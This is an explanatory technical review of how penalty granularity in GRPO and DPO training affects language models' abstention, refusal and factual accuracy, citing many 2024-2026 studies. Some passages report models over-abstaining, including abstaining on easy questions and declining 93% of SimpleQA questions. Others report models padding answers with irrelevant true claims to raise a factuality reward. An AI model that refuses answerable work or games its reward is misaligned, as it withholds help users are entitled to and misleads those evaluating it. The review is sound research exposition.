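Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each right 90% of the time, and abstaining earns 0.5. At the start, the chance of success is 35%, which is worth less than abstaining, so the rule stops at once and earns 0.5. Now suppose the model instead takes five steps and can then tell whether they are right. In 59% of cases they are, and it continues with a 59% chance of success. In the rest it stops and earns 0.5. This averages 0.55, which is better than stopping at the start. The rule stops too early because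 its estimate leaves out the option of stopping later. *Knowing When to Quit* proves that the rule is the best policy only if the underlying model is already optimal at the task and the objective has no KL anchor.

The rule did well in tests despite imperfect estimates. On competition mathematics, the small model Phi-3 solved 16% of problems when it answered all of them. When the cut-off was set so that it abstained on 90% of problems, it solved 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. In a test on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the rule had to stop 30% of responses before all the remaining ones were non-toxic, while the best alternative had to stop 60%.

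The reward for stopping is the same after nine sound steps as after none, so this is all-or-nothing scoring with repeated chances to abstain. It suits a calculation, where half a solution is worth little, better than a biography, where nine true sentences are still useful. *Knowing When to Quit* suggests letting the reward for stopping depend on the text so far. If that reward were V, the value of the correct claims already made, the model would compare V with p(V + v) − (1 − p)L before each new claim. It should continue when p exceeds (V + L)/(V + v + L), which is the threshold for forfeit scoring.

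## Does it matter which words are blamed for a bad response?

Once a grader has scored a biography, the training method can apply the score to every token or only to the tokens that seem responsible. If the method assigns credit without bias, this choice can affect the abstention threshold only by changing the path that training takes.

### One advantage for every token

After sampling a response, policy-gradient methods such as GRPO change the model's parameters θ by

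Δθ = η · A · [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ∇ log π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})].

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, π is the probability the model gives to each token, η is the step size and A is the advantage. Each gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. Because A multiplies the whole sum, a negative advantage penalizes every token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO works this way when the reward arrives only at the end of the response.

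Suppose the model writes "The chemist was born in Leeds and died in 1871", only the year is wrong, and A = −1. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The update lowers the logit of each token the model wrote by an amount proportional to 1 minus that token's probability. If "Leeds" had a probability of 80% and "1871" had 50%, their logits fall in the ratio 0.2 to 0.5. The logits of almost certain words like "was" barely change. The false year's logit falls more than that of "Leeds" only because the model was less certain of the year. If "Leeds" had a probability of 30% instead, its logit would fall more than the false year's.

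### Noise that averages out

People usually defend this scheme by saying that "Leeds" will also appear in good responses, which will raise its probability again. Suppose the grader scores each claim separately, with an error penalty of 4, and the model gets the birthplace right 80% of the time and the year right 50% of the time, independently. The birthplace scores 0 on average and the year −1.5, so the average total is −1.5.

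A response with the right birthplace and the right year scores 2, for an advantage of +3.5. One with the right birthplace and the wrong year scores −3, for an advantage of −1.5. The two cases are equally common, so "Leeds" receives +1 on average. A method that applied each claim's score only to that claim's tokens would give "Leeds" +1 every time. Whole-response credit gives it the same average, but randomly adds or subtracts 2.5 in each response.

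*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) writes this split in general form. If the advantage is a sum of contributions from each token, the update for one token contains its own contribution plus everyone else's, which the paper treats as noise. The noise averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1. Multiplying the gradient by a number that does not depend on which token the model picks therefore adds nothing on average. The same fact makes it safe to subtract a baseline. GRPO's baseline includes the response being updated, which in groups of eight shrinks the average update to seven eighths of its size but leaves its direction alone. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a separate matter.)

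Noise still slows learning. For the average push on "Leeds" to reach twice its standard error, training needs 25 responses that contain the word. With nine other claims as uncertain as the year, it needs 225. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives an example of two responses that share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last, so the shared tokens receive opposite signs in the two responses. The paper describes this as a high-variance estimate rather than a deterministic error. In a group of only these two responses, the opposite pushes on the shared tokens would cancel exactly.

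Credit that is too narrow is biased, and would make the model abstain too rarely. Suppose the model can write "died in" followed by a year, or "died on an unknown date". It chooses between them when it writes "in" or "on", one word before the year. At a 50% chance of being right, naming a year loses 1.5 points on average and giving no date loses none. Whole-response credit passes that loss on to the word "in", so the model learns to leave the year out. A method that penalises only the wrong year, such as "1871", puts no blame on "in", so the model may go on naming years, at best learning to pick the likelier one.

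Researchers can estimate the value of each segment without this bias by sampling many continuations from points within a response. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) notes that this takes more computation as the number of points grows. It also warns that over long training runs, the instability introduced by fine-grained signals may outweigh their benefits.

### Where the averaging breaks down

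The argument assumes many samples and small steps. A group of eight responses is far short of 25, let alone 225, so much of the averaging has to happen across updates. If unlucky samples push a good answer's probability close to zero before then, the model stops producing it, so later samples cannot restore it.

Clipping can also upset the balance between credit and blame. When a method makes several updates from one batch of responses, it weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. GRPO stops rewarding a token once this ratio passes a limit, often 1.2, but the penalty keeps growing with the ratio. A useful word whose probability has tripled would get no further credit from good responses and three times the usual blame from bad ones. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* argues that whole-response credit makes this common because useful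 tokens often receive negative advantages.

Some versions of GRPO divide each response's update by its length. Suppose a correct response of 10 tokens and a wrong one of 20 start with the same word and have advantages of +1 and −1. That word receives +1/10 − 1/20, or +0.05, instead of zero. If the lengths were swapped, it would receive −0.05. The first words often determine whether the model answers, so dividing by length favours answering when wrong responses are longer than correct ones and abstaining when they are shorter.

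Finally, all prompts share the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of one training step on the response to a different prompt into three factors: the model's current probabilities for that response, how similar the two cases' gradients are, and the push from the loss. Penalizing some words after one prompt therefore lowers their probability after similar prompts. Later samples correct such side effects only if the training data include those prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same breakdown to over-refusal but simplifies it to cover only the first token of the response.

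Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for such effects in GRPO on mathematics problems. They took one question at a time, sampled eight responses, made a single update and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. In these cases the wrong responses were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Removing all penalties usually made the probability of the correct responses rise more, but after full training it lowered average test accuracy by 1.3 points.

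Their remedy cancels the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong response that most resemble the correct ones in the model's internal representations. This raised average accuracy over standard GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the tests were small. Most of the 0.8-point gain came from one additional correct answer on a 30-question competition. The experiments did not measure abstention.

### Rejected responses in DPO

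DPO has no sampling to average over, because it usually works through a fixed set of pairs. Its loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

−log σ(β [log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where π_ref is the starting model, σ is the logistic function, and a larger β holds the model closer to its start. The log-probability of the rejected response is a sum over its tokens, so each of them receives the same negative weight. If "Leeds" appears in a rejected biography, it takes the blame in every pass through the data, unless preferred responses also contain it.

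Opening words shared by both responses are an exception, because their positive and negative terms cancel. If the preferred and rejected biographies are identical until the year in "died in 1874", only the years are left to compare. Training on pairs that differ in a single claim can therefore bring DPO close to claim-level credit without changing the algorithm.

The penalty can also move probability to places that nobody chose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering one option's logit raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest option gains most. Suppose a model has four candidates for the year of death, and training makes one gradient step of size 1 against the least likely:

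| Candidate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 70% | 80% |
| 1871 | 20% | 14% |
| 1868 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 1902 (penalised) | 1% | 0.2% |

The penalised year loses less than one percentage point, yet the top candidate gains ten, mostly from years that were not penalised. Ren and Sutherland prove that this kind of step lowers the probability of the penalised option and raises that of the likeliest other option. They also find that the effect is stronger when the penalised option was already unlikely, as it often is when the rejected responses come from people or another model. A model that samples its own responses would seldom produce 1902, so it would seldom be penalised for it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already rates as poor.

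Squeezing should make the model abstain more if the starting model's most likely response is "I don't know", but it should reinforce a confident guess if that is the most likely response instead.

Ren and Sutherland tested the effect on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the probability of nearly every response they tracked fell, including the preferred responses and rephrasings of them. Meanwhile, the average log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. They reduced the effect by first fine-tuning the model on both responses in each pair, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60%. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, instead add a term to the loss that resists further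 reductions once a rejected token's probability falls below roughly 29%.

### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Whole-response penalties can even make a safety-trained model less cautious, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues found in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They had a model generate two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. No training pair ranked compliance above refusal, so refusing every prompt would have been an optimal policy. Yet the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

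The models already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of them. A separate reward model picked the better one, and DPO penalised the other. The two refusals were similar, and training lowered the probability of both, shifting it to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses, and they reproduced it with single words. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

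A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model represents the context and each word as vectors, and a word's logit is the product of the two. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the context vector by the difference between them, −1 − (−2) = +1. The logits then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Real models have thousands of dimensions and also adjust the word vectors, which works in favour of "No". Razin and colleagues prove a theorem based on the same effect, in which the preferred word tends to lose more probability the more its vector aligns with the other word's.

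For longer responses, they measure similarity with the score

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺,

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal context vectors over the preferred and the rejected response. Pairs with higher scores caused more displacement. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less.

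This is strong evidence against the idea that penalising whole responses always makes a model more cautious. It is weaker evidence for finer penalties, because the remedy that worked changed which pairs the model saw and still penalised every token of the rejected response. The result also complicates using nearly identical pairs to isolate an error, since their similarity causes displacement.

### Weighting the rejected tokens

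Finer penalties are older than DPO. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which penalises selected tokens, such as repetitions, by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the token's probability. The push on the token's logit is proportional to p, so it fades as the token becomes less likely. In DPO the push is proportional to 1 − p, so it grows instead, though DPO weakens the update for pairs it already separates well. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had people mark the faulty passages in long answers and trained separate reward models for different kinds of error.

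Most preference data contain no such marks, so recent methods estimate which tokens deserve the blame. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, compare the gradient of each rejected token with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the data. Let s_t be the larger of these two inner products. The token's penalty is then multiplied by

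w_t = σ(−s_t / max |s|),

where the maximum is over all tokens in the rejected response. A token whose gradient points the same way as the preferred response gets a smaller weight, since penalising it would undo what the preferred response teaches. The ratio lies between −1 and 1, so the weights run from 0.27 to 0.73, and even the most useful token keeps about a quarter of its penalty.

On 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained with GAW-PO averaged 41.99%, compared with 41.02% for DPO. However, the DPO run used a learning rate five times lower. When both methods used the same rate, they performed similarly at larger values of β, and GAW-PO scored higher only when β was small enough for DPO to break down.

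In a more informative comparison, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, which was the average of the GAW-PO weights. At the smallest β, where standard DPO lost almost all of its performance, the uniform weight scored 45.73%, random weights 44.46%, and GAW-PO 47.82%. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from a weaker penalty overall. Choosing the right tokens added about two points, more than half of which came from a single coding test. The researchers did not measure abstention.

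Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem, preference labels that are wrong. They rank all tokens in a training batch by probability. If F⁺ and F⁻ are the percentile ranks of the tokens at position t in the preferred and the rejected response, that position receives the weight

w_t = γ exp(−ρ(F⁻ − F⁺)).

A position counts for less if the model gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the preferred one, which may indicate swapped labels. PORT sets γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, so the weights range from 1.1 to 2.0 and every position is strengthened. A fair test of its targeting would compare it with uniform weights of about 1.5, but the main results don't include that comparison.

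After Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a safety data set, an automated judge rated 55% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 42% for DPO. With 40% flipped, the figures were 53% and 38%. A refusal and a harmless, helpful answer can both count as safe, and the main results don't include a refusal rate, so these figures don't show whether the model's threshold for refusing moved.

In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) go further and apply the preference model to each position separately. The probability that the preferred response's next token beats the rejected one's is the logistic function of the difference in their estimated values, with a correction for the different text that precedes them. Compared with DPO, the better of their two variants raised the average over six standard tests from 59.30% to 60.95% for Mistral 7B and from 66.24% to 70.50% for Llama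 3 8B. The main results again include no abstention rate. Human or automated judges still compare whole responses, so a true birthplace in the rejected biography can still lose a comparison.

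## What have comparisons of whole-response and finer penalties found for factual errors?

Two sets of experiments on factual errors measured how much information a model still gave users after training, and their results seem to conflict. In one, whole-response rewards led to answers with little information, and a token-level rule restored some of what was lost. In the other, an all-or-nothing reward for the whole response removed most false claims and kept nearly all the true ones.

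### Penalties on single tokens

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from documents in the prompt. They counted a claim as an error if the documents contradicted it or did not support it. In a pilot, they used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in a response were wrong. When they sampled eight responses to each question, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one response with an error. A penalty on every flawed response therefore applies often and falls mostly on correct tokens.

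A whole-response penalty can also favour short answers. Suppose six of eight responses to a prompt are full answers with one error each, and two are short answers with none. If an error-free response gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0, standard GRPO gives each short answer an advantage of +1.7 and each full answer −0.6.

BALTO, the token-level method, drops this comparison between responses. A grader model splits each response into claims, checks them against the documents and marks the smallest stretch of text that makes a claim false, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue. If a response has N⁻ wrong tokens and N⁺ tokens in correct claims, the advantages are

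- −1 for each wrong token,
- N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a correct claim,
- 0 for every other token.

With three wrong tokens and 60 correct ones, each correct token gets +0.05, so the rewards and penalties both total 3. Every token in a response without errors gets zero, which removes any incentive to pad the response with safe claims. A plain "I don't know" also gets zero because it makes no claims.

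Li and colleagues report faithfulness, the share of responses with no error, and informativeness, the share that make at least as many claims as the untrained model's response to the same question. Their combined score is the product of the two. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, in percent:

| Training | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 100 (by definition) | 34.6 |
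| Whole response, all-or-nothing reward | 90.2 | 39.1 | 35.3 |
| Whole response, reward for share of correct claims | 91.7 | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| FSPO | 59.4 | 82.0 | 48.7 |
| Tokens, balanced (BALTO) | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| BALTO, but penalising the whole false claim | 82.4 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Tokens, penalty without compensation | 78.2 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Tokens, fixed +1 for correct ones | 49.6 | 77.4 | 38.4 |

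FSPO is an earlier token-level method. As Li and colleagues describe it, it starts with an advantage based on a response's share of correct claims, then reverses the sign for correct claims in below-average responses and false claims in above-average ones. In this comparison, FSPO preserved more claims than BALTO but left errors in four out of ten responses.

The all-or-nothing reward made the model much more conservative than BALTO did. But informativeness rose by 12 points when the grader instead scored the share of correct claims, with GRPO still applying that score to every token. Assigning credit to individual tokens added only seven more points. The percentages in the main comparison all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 133, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the seven-point gain is nine responses, and the two methods differ by one response on faithfulness.

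The other tests also suggest that what the grader scored mattered more than which tokens received the penalty. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, BALTO was more informative than the all-or-nothing reward in seven, but more informative than the share-of-claims reward in only five.

### Punishment without compensation

Penalizing only the wrong tokens did not by itself make the model less conservative. Without compensation for correct tokens, informativeness was 36.1%, slightly below the 39.1% under the all-or-nothing reward. The result was similar on ConFiQA, where the documents contain deliberately altered facts (92.2% against 93.5%). On RAGTruth, a mixed set of document-based tasks, the token penalty preserved more informativeness (64.0% against 55.6%).

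Decision theory predicts the weak result, since making no claims is optimal at any granularity when correct claims receive no reward. Rewarding the correct words gives the model a reason to make claims. Halving BALTO's compensation cut informativeness from 57.9% to 43.4%. Doubling it did not help either, yielding 54.1% informativeness and 90.2% faithfulness.

With a fixed reward for correct tokens, the model kept more claims and far more errors. Under per-claim scoring, +1 for a correct token and −1 for a wrong one would set the confidence threshold for making a claim at 50%, and lowering the reward to +0.3 would raise it to 77%. In training, the lower reward reduced informativeness from 77.4% to 62.4%, but faithfulness also fell, from 49.6% to 40.6%. The model said less without becoming more accurate, so the reward and penalty values are a poor guide to what this training produced.

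Penalising the whole false claim gave worse results than penalising only its wrong part. Penalising only the wrong words biases a model towards answering, but that may matter little here because the documents contain the right figure, so the model can correct the claim instead of withholding it. A model answering from memory often can't make that correction, so this result may not carry over.

Grading mistakes also made the model cautious. When Li and colleagues relabelled 20% of the correct tokens as wrong, informativeness dropped to 43.4% and faithfulness to 76.5%. Missing 20% of the wrong tokens did much less damage, leaving informativeness at 55.7% and faithfulness at 87.5%. Human annotators checked 90 samples and found that 81.3% of the claims the grader flagged were real errors, so nearly one in five was a false alarm. False alarms do more harm under all-or-nothing scoring, because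 a single one fails the whole response. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of one another, it fails a flawless 20-claim response 33% of the time and a flawless five-claim response 10% of the time.

BALTO also changed the model less. On RAGTruth, it altered about 12% of the model's parameters and reached 98% faithfulness, while the all-or-nothing reward altered about 17% and reached 93%. A model that changes less may keep more of its claims for that reason alone. A control with weaker whole-response updates would help separate this effect from that of penalty granularity.

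For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the untrained model had a higher combined score than every trained version on two of the three benchmarks. It scored 57.1 on FinLLM-Eval and 62.2 on RAGTruth, while BALTO, the best of the trained versions, scored 37.3 and 53.3. On ConFiQA, BALTO raised the score from 80.3 to 95.2. However, the informativeness measure counts false claims as well as true ones. A response that drops one false claim and keeps the other nineteen claims counts as uninformative, so removing a false claim can lower the combined score even though a developer would want that edit.

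### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the correct claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used almost the same all-or-nothing reward on models that answer from memory. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is the no-contradiction reward described under forfeit scoring, with web pages as the evidence. They compared it with a reward based on VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024), which splits a response into verifiable claims and looks for evidence supporting each one. Both rewards used GRPO, so the comparison varies the unit of scoring and keeps the unit of credit the same.

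For Qwen3-8B, the results in percent were:

| Measure | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, average of two long-form sets | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers on PopQA (short factual questions) | 71.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers on GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0 | 41.1 | 28.3 |
| Score on AlpacaEval (quality of chat answers) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
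| Average of ten tests of general ability | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The paper also reports a drop in false claims from 76.2% to 45.8% for biographies alone. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were false. Most of these biographies would probably fail the informativeness measure in *BALTO*, because they make fewer than half as many claims as before. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from differences in what they count.

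On short questions from PopQA, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, up from about 8% before training. The share of questions it got wrong fell by 44 percentage points, while the share it got right fell by only about two. If it had abstained at random, the share it got right would have fallen by about ten points. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced the model's ability to answer correctly.

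The VeriScore reward damaged chat quality far more than Binary RAR did, although Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual number. Granularity alone does not explain this difference, because the two rewards also define errors differently. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, while VeriScore gives no credit to a claim without supporting evidence, so a true but obscure detail may lower the VeriScore reward without affecting Binary RAR. Making the reward binary is also not enough to preserve quality, since a pass-or-fail version of VeriScore with a cut-off of 0.5 still lowered it.

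### Why correct answers survived

Binary RAR gives an abstention a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so Chow's rule puts the threshold at 100%. The KL anchor changes the calculation. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the best policy for that objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the starting probability of response y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model. This multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 1 by e^1000 relative to one with a reward of 0, leaving wrong answers with almost no probability. Correct answers and abstentions gain the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

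Suppose the model starts with these probabilities on an easy question and a hard one:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Easy question, at the optimum | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Hard question, before training | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Hard question, at the optimum | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The model keeps answering the easy question and abstains half the time on the hard one. Without the anchor, always abstaining would score the same as always answering correctly.

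By the same arithmetic, responses become shorter on average even without a reward for brevity. Suppose 90% of the starting biographies are long and 10% are short, and that 10% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones are free of errors. Long error-free biographies then make up 9% of the total, and short error-free ones make up 6%. At the optimum, where only error-free biographies remain, 40% are short, up from 10%.

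However, the formula assumes that training can distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, which is realistic only for questions repeated during training. On a new question, the model may only be able to choose between answering and abstaining. If its answer is right with probability p, the optimum multiplies the odds of answering by exp(−(1 − p)/β). For p = 90% and β = 0.001, the factor is e^−100, so the model abstains. Even a model that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of answering must be right about 99.5% of the time to remain more likely to answer than abstain.

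The trained model was far from this point. It still answered 45% of PopQA questions and got most of those wrong, so the anchor alone doesn't explain why it avoided collapse. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped a run if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. A model that gives empty answers would do badly on AlpacaEval, so this rule stops a run that is moving toward empty answers. It also means the good general scores partly reflect when training stopped.

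In their test of different anchor strengths, raising β from 0.001 to just 0.003 was enough to keep the model from learning to give short, uninformative answers. The main run on the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at 0.001, while the one on the 4-billion-parameter model used 0.003, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

### Padding with true claims

The damage from the VeriScore reward raises the question of whether scoring claims harms quality in general. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a fuller version. If F of a response's T claims have support, the reward is

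F/(T + 1) + a log(1 + F) + bW,

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the response to a reference response and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and the weights a and b set how much the last two count.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also affects the threshold for adding a claim. A claim that is right with probability p raises the first term on average when p exceeds F/(T + 1). This threshold is zero for the first claim and 90% for the tenth if the first nine were correct. A claim that is almost certainly true clears the threshold however long the response is, whether or not it helps to answer the question.

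Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
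| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

None of these rewards reduced the number of supported claims. With the precision term alone, responses contained more true claims but were less useful. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. The relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the percentage of supported claims and do not mention a relevance term. The loss of quality they saw may therefore come from the lack of that term rather than from claim scoring itself.

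Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. In one case, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. Without the padding, the reply would have been an honest abstention with a precision term of zero.

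The reward favours padding, but this does not prove that training caused the padding. Irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, and the range across all methods that wrote long answers was 36% to 46%. The relevance filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography from the trained model and 1.4 from the untrained one. It probably removes too many, because two human annotators confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels on claims where they agreed with each other.

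Amatya and colleagues also used about a tenth of the published training steps and trained a small add-on to the model rather than all its parameters. On biographies, precision rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original work. This result is weak evidence about what the full training would do. Their version abstained on 41% of SimpleQA questions, down from 81%, and on 37% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 11%. The supervised stage before reinforcement learning had already produced both shifts, so neither is evidence about the penalty.

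Their results for KnowRL, a method for short questions, show how an accuracy score can hide a rise in abstention. KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being correct is above 67%. On 500 SimpleQA questions, 5.71% of the published model's answers were correct, compared with 2.00% of its starting model's. But the share of questions declined rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

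### What separates the results

Luo and colleagues trained five models with Binary RAR and with the VeriScore-based reward, as baselines for their own method. They scored responses on a measure that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Averaged over five benchmarks, the scores for the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other for every model. Neither reward meaningfully improved on the untrained Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains for both. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the score for supported claims from 68 to about 81 and left precision almost unchanged, which is the opposite of a shift towards caution. The paper reports no anchor strength or stopping rule for these runs, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

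Anchors may also explain part of the gap between *BALTO* and Binary RAR. The training objectives that Li and colleagues give for their own method and for GRPO contain no KL term, so under their all-or-nothing reward, nothing in the objective preserved the starting ratio of long error-free answers to short ones. Binary RAR had both an anchor and a stopping rule triggered by lost quality.

The tasks also differ. When the prompt includes the documents, a model can often replace a false figure with the true one, and a penalty on the wrong tokens marks where the correction is needed. A model working from memory has to either answer or abstain. *BALTO* does not measure that choice, because its tests count claims and errors but not abstentions.

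The methods also reward abstaining differently. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the maximum reward, while BALTO gives it neither credit nor blame. Under the VeriScore-based reward, it earns nothing from the precision and detail terms, so even a doubtful first claim does better on those terms. These differences would shift the abstention threshold even if every method used the same granularity. None of these experiments tests a model that answers from memory while changing only the unit of credit and keeping the reward for abstaining, the anchor and the stopping rule fixed.

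## Why does penalising errors sometimes teach a model to abstain on everything?

Chow's rule gives the best policy for a set of penalties, but gradient training changes the model in small steps, and each step depends on the responses the current model gives. Che and colleagues show how these steps can lead a model to abstain on questions it would almost certainly get right, even though abstaining on them lowers its score.

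### How a closing gate stops learning

Their analysis separates the decision to answer from the content of the answer. For each question the model has a raw score v, and it answers with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−v). Che and colleagues call this decision a gate. If the answer is right with probability q, answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average and abstaining earns zero, so the expected score is P × m. The gradient of that score with respect to v is

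P(1 − P) × m.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time. It falls to about 0.01 when the model answers 1% of the time, and to about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. A model that rarely answers also gets little evidence about the reward for answering.

The KL anchor is supposed to pull such a model back towards its starting point, v₀. With strength β, its pull on v is

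P(1 − P) × β(v₀ − v).

The KL penalty's pull towards the original model contains the same factor. The distance v₀ − v grows as the model abstains more, but P shrinks exponentially with that distance, so the pull fades too. The total penalty for abstaining on everything is also limited. For a model that began by answering 99% of questions, the KL divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6, which at β = 0.001 subtracts less than 0.005 points per question. If the divergence were measured in the opposite direction, the penalty would keep growing as P approached zero and its pull would not fade, but standard training doesn't use that direction. The usual penalty can even favour abstaining, because a model whose answers have drifted from the original model's is penalised for the drift only when it answers.

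### Why the gate closes on easy questions

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance that the model answers correctly, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 82%. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. A model that answers everything averages −2.36 points per question, while the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, averages +0.15.

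If every question had its own v, training would reach that policy. The reward pushes v up for an easy question however small P becomes, so the shrinking factor slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Che and colleagues prove that each v would settle at v₀ + m/β. With β = 0.001, that is above +700 for the easy questions and below −3,000 for the hard ones. The anchor would cause wrong decisions only for questions extremely close to the threshold.

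A language model computes v from internal signals, and some of that computation is common to all questions. Che and colleagues represent this as v = cφ + b, where φ is a confidence signal between 0 and 1, c is its weight, and b is a bias shared by all questions. In the example, if all gates are equally open, the hard questions push b down about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it up, so b falls and the gate closes on both kinds of question. Training could keep the easy questions open by changing c, but the gradient for c shrinks along with the other gradients.

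In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, a model collapses into abstaining on every question only if three conditions hold: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a bounded readout like cφ + b, and abstaining is an action the model takes instead of answering. Their remedy removes the third condition by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying a threshold only at deployment.

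This failure is hard to see in the reward curve. In the example, moving from answering everything to abstaining on everything raises the average score from −2.36 to 0, which is 94% of the improvement possible with the best policy. Once P is small, the average score approaches zero roughly as −1/t, where t is training time, so the curve looks like ordinary progress levelling off.

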